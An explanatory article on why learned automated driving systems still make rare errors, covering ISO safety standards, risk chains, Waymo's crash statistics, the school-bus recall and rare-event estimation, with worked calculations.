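# Why Reliable Learned Driving Systems Still Make Occasional Errors, and How to Set Acceptance Tests for Them

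## What counts as reliable, and what counts as an abnormal output

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is on, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and responding to other road users. Driverless taxis use an ADS. Assistance features that steer and brake while a human driver supervises are not ADSs, though they use much of the same technology and fail in many of the same ways.

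A modern ADS contains learned components, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. These components are nearly always right but occasionally plainly wrong. An abnormal output is a perception result, plan or control command that is wrong for the situation even though nothing in the system is broken. Reliability describes the whole vehicle over many miles. A reliable ADS has a low rate of harm per mile in the conditions its makers built it for. A fleet can therefore be reliable even if its computers often produce abnormal outputs.

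### From sensors to motion

The older way to build an ADS is a pipeline of four modules. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser-scanner (lidar) points into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "cyclist". Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

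Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this division gives each module a clear objective and produces failures that engineers can interpret. But they object that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner works from a summary that omits part of the sensor data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) points out that errors also pass from one module to the next, so if perception misses a cyclist, the prediction module cannot forecast where the cyclist will go.

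End-to-end systems learn the connections between stages that engineers would otherwise design by hand. In the narrowest version, one neural network maps camera images directly to steering. PilotNet, a research system trained on human demonstrations, worked this way. Many later designs keep internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction, but engineers train the stages together to improve the final plan. The survey calls these designs "modular end-to-end".

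Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, outlines the learned parts of its driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). They include an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions, and a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for scenes that need more interpretation. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a decoder that produces driving actions as well as predictions of other road users, so learning extends well into planning. In *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the company's post, bengravell mentions a separate onboard check on the driving model and guesses that this check is not learned. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the vision-language part close to what Tesla and the developer Wayve describe for their own systems.

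*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) goes further, arguing that end-to-end learning is displacing the modular pipeline across the industry, starting with cars that a human still supervises. Even if that is right, the four names remain useful because a wrong object, a wrong forecast and a wrong path are different mistakes.

An ADS is meant to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is a set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) also counts the system's own state, such as its speed and sensing capabilities, among those conditions. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, below 45 mph, without snow. Only Level 5, the highest level on the usual scale of driving automation, has an unlimited ODD.

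A rate of harm means little without the operational design domain (ODD) it was measured in, since a low rate on dry suburban streets is weak evidence of safety on a highway in fog. Conditions can also change during a trip. If ice blocks a sensor, the system needs a fallback, which is a way to reduce risk when it cannot continue normally, such as pulling over.

### Broken parts and insufficient ones

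Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value, and systematic ones, such as a programming mistake. In both cases the vehicle departs from its design because something malfunctioned.

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise without any of those faults in a system that relies on sensing its surroundings. ISO singles out machine learning as a technology to which this applies.

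In the standard, ISO calls the cause a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range or a classifier that confuses two kinds of object.

A workshop self-test can detect a dead camera, but it can't detect that a network has labeled a blowing plastic bag as a child, because every number in the network still has the value set in training and the computer did every multiplication correctly. The error would return on a new computer running the same network.

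One could classify a network's mislabeling of plastic bags as a systematic fault, since it reflects a design defect. ISO concedes this reading is possible, but it wrote a separate standard because ISO 26262 guards against departures from the intended functionality, on the assumption that the functionality itself is safe. With a learned component, that assumption is in doubt.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that ISO 21448 treats "intended" as a synonym for "specified". But what society demands, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ.

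### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts traffic scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, which means conduct of the whole vehicle that could cause harm. Braking for nothing is hazardous behaviour. So is driving past a stopped school bus, as driverless taxis have done. The sorting gives four areas, here with invented examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
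|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian at a marked crossing in daylight, which the system handles | Area 2: low sun behind a traffic light, which engineers have seen cause errors |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd vehicle nobody considered, which the system happens to handle | Area 3: an odd vehicle nobody considered, which the system fails to detect |

Which column a scenario belongs in depends on the system as well as the road. A scenario can be harmless for one ADS and hazardous for another, and a software update can move it to a different column.

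The developer can examine each scenario in Area 2, estimate its risk and change the design. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the safety argument for Area 3 has to rest on statistical testing, because nobody can list the scenarios it contains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the overall goal as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

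Reichenbächer and colleagues qualify that goal by noting that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could discover and fix fifty scenarios that each occur once in ten years and barely change the chance of a crash. One scenario that occurs every morning could matter more than all fifty. The sorting still helps explain why a mature system's errors look so strange from outside. Once engineers have dealt with the common problems they know about, a larger share of the remaining problems are ones nobody thought of.

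### From trigger to harm

A functional insufficiency can remain in a system for years without effect, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only when a circumstance called a triggering condition occurs. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists five groups of triggering conditions: environmental conditions such as weather and light, road layout and roadside objects, communication problems and other interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour. Several conditions can also build up gradually before hazardous behaviour occurs.

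ISO illustrates the chain with automatic emergency braking on a highway. The system classifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead because of some feature of the sign and the circumstances of the approach. This misclassification is the abnormal output (ISO's nearest term is "output insufficiency"). The car then brakes hard on an open road, which is the hazardous behaviour. If another car is following closely, the situation becomes a hazardous event, and someone may get hurt if that car fails to stop in time.

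Most such chains end early. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, make the point for this very case: not every unintended braking leads to a rear-end collision. Each link has its own rate. Here is the chain for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, with every number invented:

| Link | Chance, given the link before | Events a week |
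|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a sign at an awkward angle in low sun | once per 1,000 miles | 2,000 |
| Abnormal output: the system reports a stopped car | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| Hazardous behaviour: the vehicle brakes hard | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Hazardous event: another car is close behind | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Harm: a collision injures someone | 1 in 50 | 0.04 |

The result is about two injuries a year, or one per 50 million miles. Thousands of awkward signs turn up every week, but an analyst who counted only injuries would wait about six months, on average, for the first one.

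Putze and colleagues write such chains as a product of conditional probabilities. With the abnormal output as a link of its own, the formula is:

rate of harm = r(T) × P(O | T) × P(B | O, T) × P(E | B, O, T) × P(H | E, B, O, T)

Here r(T) is the rate at which the trigger occurs, O is the abnormal output, B is the hazardous behaviour, E is the hazardous event and H is the harm. P(O | T) is the probability of the abnormal output given that the trigger is present. We can also use the product to work back from an acceptance criterion, which is the highest tolerable rate of harm, to a limit on phantom braking.

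The conditions after the bars are easy to leave out, but doing so can make the estimate of harm too low. For much of the year, the sun is low during commuting hours, when another car is likely to be close behind. If the chance of a close follower is 1 in 5 over the whole day but 2 in 5 at sunset, using the daily average understates the harm from this chain by half. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence when they count on low exposure to reduce the risk.

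Real systems also have many chains that end in the same injury. Putze and colleagues give the example of sheets of ice on a truck's roof. In one chain, the ADS cannot properly observe the ice and keeps its ordinary distance, and the ice falls and hits the car. Keeping an ordinary distance is hazardous behaviour here, even though the vehicle has done nothing unusual. In another chain, the ice falls and the ADS swerves towards a car in the next lane. The total risk of a given harm is at most the sum of the risks from all its chains, and it can be less because one crash can belong to two chains. Putze and colleagues criticise a worked example in ISO 21448 for leaving out this sum and for taking the later probabilities from field data, as if they did not depend on the system. But an ADS that prefers highway routes, for instance, will spend more time behind trucks.

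### 360,000 wrong outputs a week

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a perception network produces 10 outputs a second and that 99.99% of them are right. The fleet drives its 2 million miles a week at an average of 20 mph, which takes 100,000 hours, or 360 million seconds. The network therefore produces 3.6 billion outputs a week, of which 360,000 are wrong. Each car gets a wrong output about every 17 minutes of driving.

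Most abnormal outputs do no harm. The next output arrives a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved about three feet, and software that combines measurements over time can discard a single odd one. Many errors concern objects that do not affect the plan, such as a van parked across the street that is labelled as a truck. Others change the plan only slightly, or at a moment when nobody is near.

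How the errors cluster matters far more than their total. Each camera frame looks much like the one before it, so whatever caused one error is usually still in view in the next frame, and real errors tend to come in runs. If errors were independent, the fleet would see two in a row about 36 times a week and three in a row about once in five years. The same 360,000 errors could be 360,000 isolated wrong outputs or 7,200 episodes of five seconds each, and a car at 20 mph covers nearly 150 feet in five seconds.

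The accuracy figure is the same either way. The number of wrong outputs also depends on choices that have little to do with safety. Running the network 20 times a second instead of 10, at the same accuracy, doubles the wrong outputs to 720,000, though the car is no more dangerous and may well react sooner.

Average accuracy hides the worst case. Suppose overturned trucks are in view for 10 of the fleet's 100,000 hours each week, and the network gets every one of those frames wrong and all the others right. Its accuracy is 99.99%, the same as that of a network that makes as many errors scattered over empty roads. We can tell which of the two is safe to put in a car only by tracing how the errors affect what the vehicle does over many miles.

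## The record of driverless fleets

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. They have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The school bus incidents don't show up in the crash statistics because none of them is known to have involved a collision.

### Crash rates against human drivers

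Waymo reports on its public data hub that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
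|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Most of the counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the human figure as exact. They account only for chance variation, so any error in the human figure would add to the uncertainty.

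The most striking result, the reduction in serious injuries, is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies these from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three additional crashes of this kind would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%. The results have held steady as mileage has grown. In June, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the first three outcomes, over 220 million miles.

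The newest peer-reviewed version is a 2025 paper by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) lists its main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

The gains vary a lot by type of crash. On the hub, Waymo has 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, it has 88 compared with 169, a reduction of only 48%. The comparison ignores fault, so we can't tell from it how many of the 88 were inattentive drivers running into a Waymo and how many followed phantom braking by the Waymo.

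Insurance claims give a second measure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with human drivers in the latest generation of cars, which have modern assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on whether someone called the police, but Waymo took part in this study of its own cars.

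### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo chose the comparison and has an obvious interest in the result. But it uses crash reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it publishes the mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a report by the broadcaster NPR, cites analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI that support the claim of fewer crashes. Hawkins (2026), reporting on an earlier release, notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

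A driverless fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate it is compared with has to count crashed vehicles too, rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022 the national rate was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Comparing that baseline with a fleet's vehicle-level rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

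Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, by contrast, increases the reduction it reports. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, for which it has no good estimate of underreporting.

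The comparison with human drivers also depends on location. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This gives human rates of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but only 30% of the fleet's miles. If we exclude the city, the overall reduction falls to about 73%. If we also remove the correction for unreported crashes, which makes the test deliberately harsh, the reduction is still about 60%.

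Some differences remain that nobody can adjust for yet. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has no data on how many miles people drive at each hour. A taxi fleet may well do more of its driving at night than commuters do, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right average for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce crashes, but a weaker test of whether a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. There is no reliable mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers alone.

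### Where the miles run out

The data don't yet support a claim about deaths. Waymo's main comparisons count deaths only as part of "serious injury or worse". *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the rate of fatal crashes for US drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would mean roughly three or four over Waymo's 271 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 2–5% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, and an 11–20% chance of at most one. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore be only borderline evidence that the fleet is safer than the average driver, and a record with one would be too weak to settle the question.

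That calculation is also generous, since the national figure includes rural highways and other roads unlike the city streets where Waymo drives. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths plausible. But a rare error of the kind people worry about in learned systems could kill someone without having caused any of the recorded injuries.

Other operators have much shorter records. Amazon's Zoox opened a driverless service in Las Vegas in 2025, according to eWeek. Suppose a fleet of that age has driven 1 million miles (an invented figure) and has had two injury crashes. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, human drivers would have had about four. With so few crashes, the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from 94% below the benchmark to nearly double it. Human drivers would have had only 0.2 serious crashes over the same distance.

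Crash rates often can't be calculated because no mileage figure is available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator that files crash reports with NHTSA, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. Two companies could have the same mix but very different crash rates. On Waymo's hub, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praises the company for publishing its mileage and hopes that others will follow.

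### The school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then pulled around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove down the full length of the other side, past the stop arm. A television station aired video of the incident.

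NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency listed only that incident. But it noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and called the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high".

By November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars drove around stopped school buses. Five had happened since November 5. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road when the car drove on. The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo about the violations that day, and the district asked the company to stop operating between 5:20 and 9:30 in the morning and between 3 and 7 in the afternoon. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so,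 whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. A district spokesperson says in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo refused to suspend service.

On December 10, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. It explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the stop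 arm to get out of the way.

This was a functional insufficiency, because a reasonable rule worked badly with a new set of predictions even though no part had broken. Waymo doesn't specify in the recall report what it changed in the prediction method.

Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, after the company's monitoring showed its cars passing school buses more often. On October 30 a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Between November 5 and 17 Waymo updated every affected car with software that prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way, so the fix was in place before the recall. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the company believed the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this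 area.

The stated cause does not explain every incident. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14, leaving at least seven of Austin's 19 incidents unexplained. According to a spokesperson in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

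In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, but the violations continued. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transportation director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Four hours in a parking lot can't verify a fix for an error this rare; a later section calculates how many encounters without a violation would. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, and reports a total of 24 since August. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes video of the December 19 incident, in which a Waymo slows but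 doesn't stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

We know the most about the January 12 case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out.

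This failure looks different from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly, and a human gave it the wrong answer. Correcting the priority-vehicle feature would not have helped. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance a month earlier, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Austin issues more than 7,000 of these violations a year. Waymo's 24 are a small fraction of that. The district's police respond that about 98% of the people they cite don't get a second citation that semester, whereas Waymo kept getting them. That comparison is a bit unfair, because Waymo's fleet meets many more stopped buses than one commuter does. But the police have a point, because one person's bad habit affects only one car, while the August release introduced the same fault in some 3,000 cars.

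Peña has spoken of "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure) for the 20 weeks to mid-January, the 30 or so known violations in Austin and Atlanta would amount to one in 2,000 encounters, which is still one every few days. The true rate could be much higher, because many buses elsewhere may have no cameras to record violations. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

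On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency will also examine what caused the later incidents, as Reuters reports in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It has not found that the remedy failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to a reading of the filing by Bot Mutiny, a small site, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

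How bad "a majority" is also depends on how many miles the fleet drove in each period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. The fleet drove about five times as far in the first half of 2026 alone, so the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if the rate per mile had fallen by three quarters.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it suggests some improvement, since there were 24 violations in Austin alone over the previous autumn and early winter. But citations are a loose measure of what the cars did, because in Austin a bus camera has to record the car, a contractor's staff have to pick out the clip, and a police officer has to agree that it shows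 an offence. Schools were also closed for the summer during a good part of the eight months without citations.

### The Santa Monica collision and other recalls

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its own peer-reviewed model.

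That may be true, but the model compares reactions in "this same situation", once the child has appeared. The most important question is whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. NHTSA said in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would examine this. A careful driver might not have been doing 17 mph there. The NTSB also opened an investigation. When Reuters mentioned the NHTSA inquiry in November 2026, it reported no outcome.

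Two recalls in 2026 concerned standing water and freeway construction zones. The first covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, while the permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026). The second covered 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and began resuming freeway service on June 25 (NHTSA, 2026).

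In both cases Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. It could keep cars off freeways immediately, but teaching the software to recognise a closed freeway took longer. Such restrictions also improve the fleet's crash rate, but the new rate applies only to the narrower domain.

### Errors that leave no record

Fleet crash data cover only collisions, so they omit errors such as illegally passing a school bus, running a red light at an empty junction or missing a cyclist by a foot. The school bus errors came to light through cameras that districts had put on buses, a video that a television station had obtained, and Waymo's own monitoring. Few crosswalks have cameras to detect cars that fail to yield. An operator can search its own logs, but it has to know what to look for, and if the software misread a scene, the logs may record the misreading as fact.

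Waymo also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data don't count untouched vehicles as part of a crash. This keeps Waymo's crash data comparable with the data on human drivers, but it means the comparison omits a crash in which a Waymo stops abruptly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other.

The record also combines miles from many versions of the software. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 with a very low crash rate, but the release that sent cars past school buses is dated August 20, after those miles were driven.

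## Why training data cannot remove every error

More training data often reduces errors, but how much it helps depends on the cause. A network that confuses cyclists with signposts at dusk will usually improve if engineers train it on more examples of cyclists at dusk. But more recordings will not enable a camera to see through a parked van, or determine what a car should do in a case where nobody has decided the correct behavior.

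### Hidden children and undecided pedestrians

Suppose 100 pedestrians standing at a curb look identical to a car's sensors, but 70 will wait and 30 will step into the road. The best prediction for each of them is "will wait", and it will be wrong 30 times. Training on a million more pedestrians wouldn't help, because nothing in the sensor data distinguishes the 30 from the 70.

This 30% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from a given set of inputs. For an input x and possible outcomes y, the formula is:

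Bayes error = average over x of [1 − max P(y | x)]

The maximum is the probability of the likeliest outcome, so the bracket is the chance that the best guess is wrong.

Better inputs can lower the Bayes error even though more data can't. Suppose a sharper camera shows which pedestrians are looking at their phones. The 100 might then divide into 60 people, of whom 3 step out, and 40 people, of whom 27 step out. The best guesses are now wrong 3 + 13 = 16 times. Some uncertainty would remain with any camera, since a pedestrian may not have decided yet whether to step out. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, attribute part of the uncertainty in traffic to road users whose behaviour is inherently random.

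Sensor noise can also cause errors that training data cannot remove. At long range in the rain, a dark tire on the road and a wet patch might produce the same few lidar points. Lowering the threshold for reporting an obstacle makes the car brake for more wet patches, while raising it makes the car miss more tires.

A wrong prediction doesn't have to become a crash. The planner can slow down for a 30% chance that someone will step out, and more data does help here, because it makes the 30% more accurate. The hard case is a person the car can't see at all, such as a child behind a parked van. The distance a car needs to stop is:

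d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the time between the child's appearance and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. The table assumes half a second for t and 22.5 feet per second squared for a, which is firm braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (36.7 ft/s) | 18 ft | 30 ft | 48 ft |
| 15 mph (22 ft/s) | 11 ft | 11 ft | 22 ft |

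If the child steps out 25 feet ahead, the car doing 15 mph stops with three feet to spare. The car doing 25 mph covers 18 feet before its brakes come on and hits the child at about 22 mph.

Near the limit, a small difference in speed can determine whether a car stops in time. By this formula, the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica would have stopped in time if it had been going roughly 1 mph slower before it braked. That estimate uses the company's speeds for the crash but assumes the same reaction time and deceleration as above.

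A child can also step out less than 25 feet from the car. To stop within 10 feet, the car has to be going less than 9 mph, and to stop within 5 feet, only about 5 mph. No speed above zero is slow enough for every distance. Hardly anyone would ride in driverless taxis that slowed to 5 mph past every row of parked cars, and we don't ask human drivers to go that slowly either. So somebody has to choose a speed that leaves some risk. Data can improve that choice by showing where children tend to appear, such as outside a school at drop-off time, but it can't eliminate the risk while the car is moving.

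### Situations nobody has recorded

Some errors happen because the training data held nothing like the situation. It seems impossible to estimate how often this will happen, since the situations are by definition missing from the log. But Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimate is:

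chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

To see why this works, suppose someone has seen every observation in the log except one. The missing observation would be new to them only if the full log contains its kind just once. The share of observations that would be new in this way is therefore the number of kinds seen once, divided by the total number of observations.

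In a hypothetical example, engineers have logged 1 million unusual encounters and sorted them into kinds, 2,000 of which appear only once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is about 2,000 in 1 million, or 0.2%. A fleet that has 10,000 unusual encounters a week would therefore meet a new kind about 20 times a week. If the system mishandles one new kind in a hundred, it makes one such error about every five weeks.

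The estimate is good on average, but it can be too imprecise when the true chance is very small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at a little over 0.6 divided by the number of observations. For a million observations, that allows a typical error of up to 0.08 percentage points, which is tolerable next to 0.2% but makes the estimate useless if the true chance is one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can keep the error small relative to such a small chance without assumptions about how the kinds are distributed.

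Driving logs also break the assumption that observations are independent. If 50 cars pass the same overturned truck on Monday, the log records that kind of event 50 times instead of once, so the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort events. Separating "loose horse on a freeway at night" from "animal on the road", for example, tends to produce more kinds seen only once.

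A network may need more than one example of a kind of situation to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea by adding up the probabilities of all kinds with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. If a network needs 50 examples to handle a kind reliably, this total is more useful than the probability of unseen kinds alone, and is always at least as large.

How fast the chance of novelty falls depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning the rare kinds. If there were only 4,000 kinds of unusual encounter, all equally common, a log of 1 million would contain each about 250 times and almost nothing would be new. In a heavy tail there are always more kinds, each rarer than the last. Suppose the number of kinds grows as the square root of the number of observations. Then about half the kinds at any time have been seen only once, and the example continues like this:

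| Unusual encounters logged | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 billion | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0.002% |

If the number of kinds of driving situation seen in training grows as the square root of the amount of data, each hundredfold increase in data cuts the chance of meeting a new kind by a factor of only 10. The square root is an assumption, and the tail of rare situations could be heavier. If the number of kinds grew as the 0.8 power of the data, the same increase would cut the chance by a factor of only 2.5.

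A growing fleet can therefore become safer per mile while the public sees it make more strange errors. If the fleet in the example and its log both grow a hundredfold, the fleet will have 1 million unusual encounters a week. Of these, 0.02%, or 200, will be new, up from 20 before.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that when the distribution of hazardous scenarios has a heavy tail, a developer may not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown ones to be highly confident of safety. This can be true even when the system performs well on every known hazard.

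Recordings of rare situations are also a tiny part of any driving log. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public collection of them. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, software that searched for things like debris and reckless cyclists selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in 3,000 of the original driving. The software searched mainly by category, so it was best at finding rare situations that somebody had already thought of.

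### The curse of rarity

Even when a rare event is in the training data, a network may learn little from it. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is how the network's parameters should change to do better on that example. The computer then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

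Suppose one example in 1,000 is safety-critical, and only those examples contain useful information about avoiding crashes. The gradients of the other 999 point in random directions, so they tend to cancel out, but they leave some noise in any one batch. If a critical gradient is about as large as the typical noise in one example, the critical examples add a signal to the average gradient that is a thousandth of that size. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes about 1 million examples for the noise to fall to the level of the signal.

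If the computer set the gradients from ordinary examples to zero, about 1,000 examples would be enough. More generally, Liu and Feng prove that when critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the average over all the data is at least 1/ρ times that of an average that uses only the critical examples. For events with a probability of one in a million, averaging over all the data therefore takes at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

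The proof assumes that ordinary examples have gradients as large as critical ones. Liu and Feng expect this to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. A network that already follows lanes well should have small gradients on lane-following, so the factor of a million is probably too pessimistic for a mature system.

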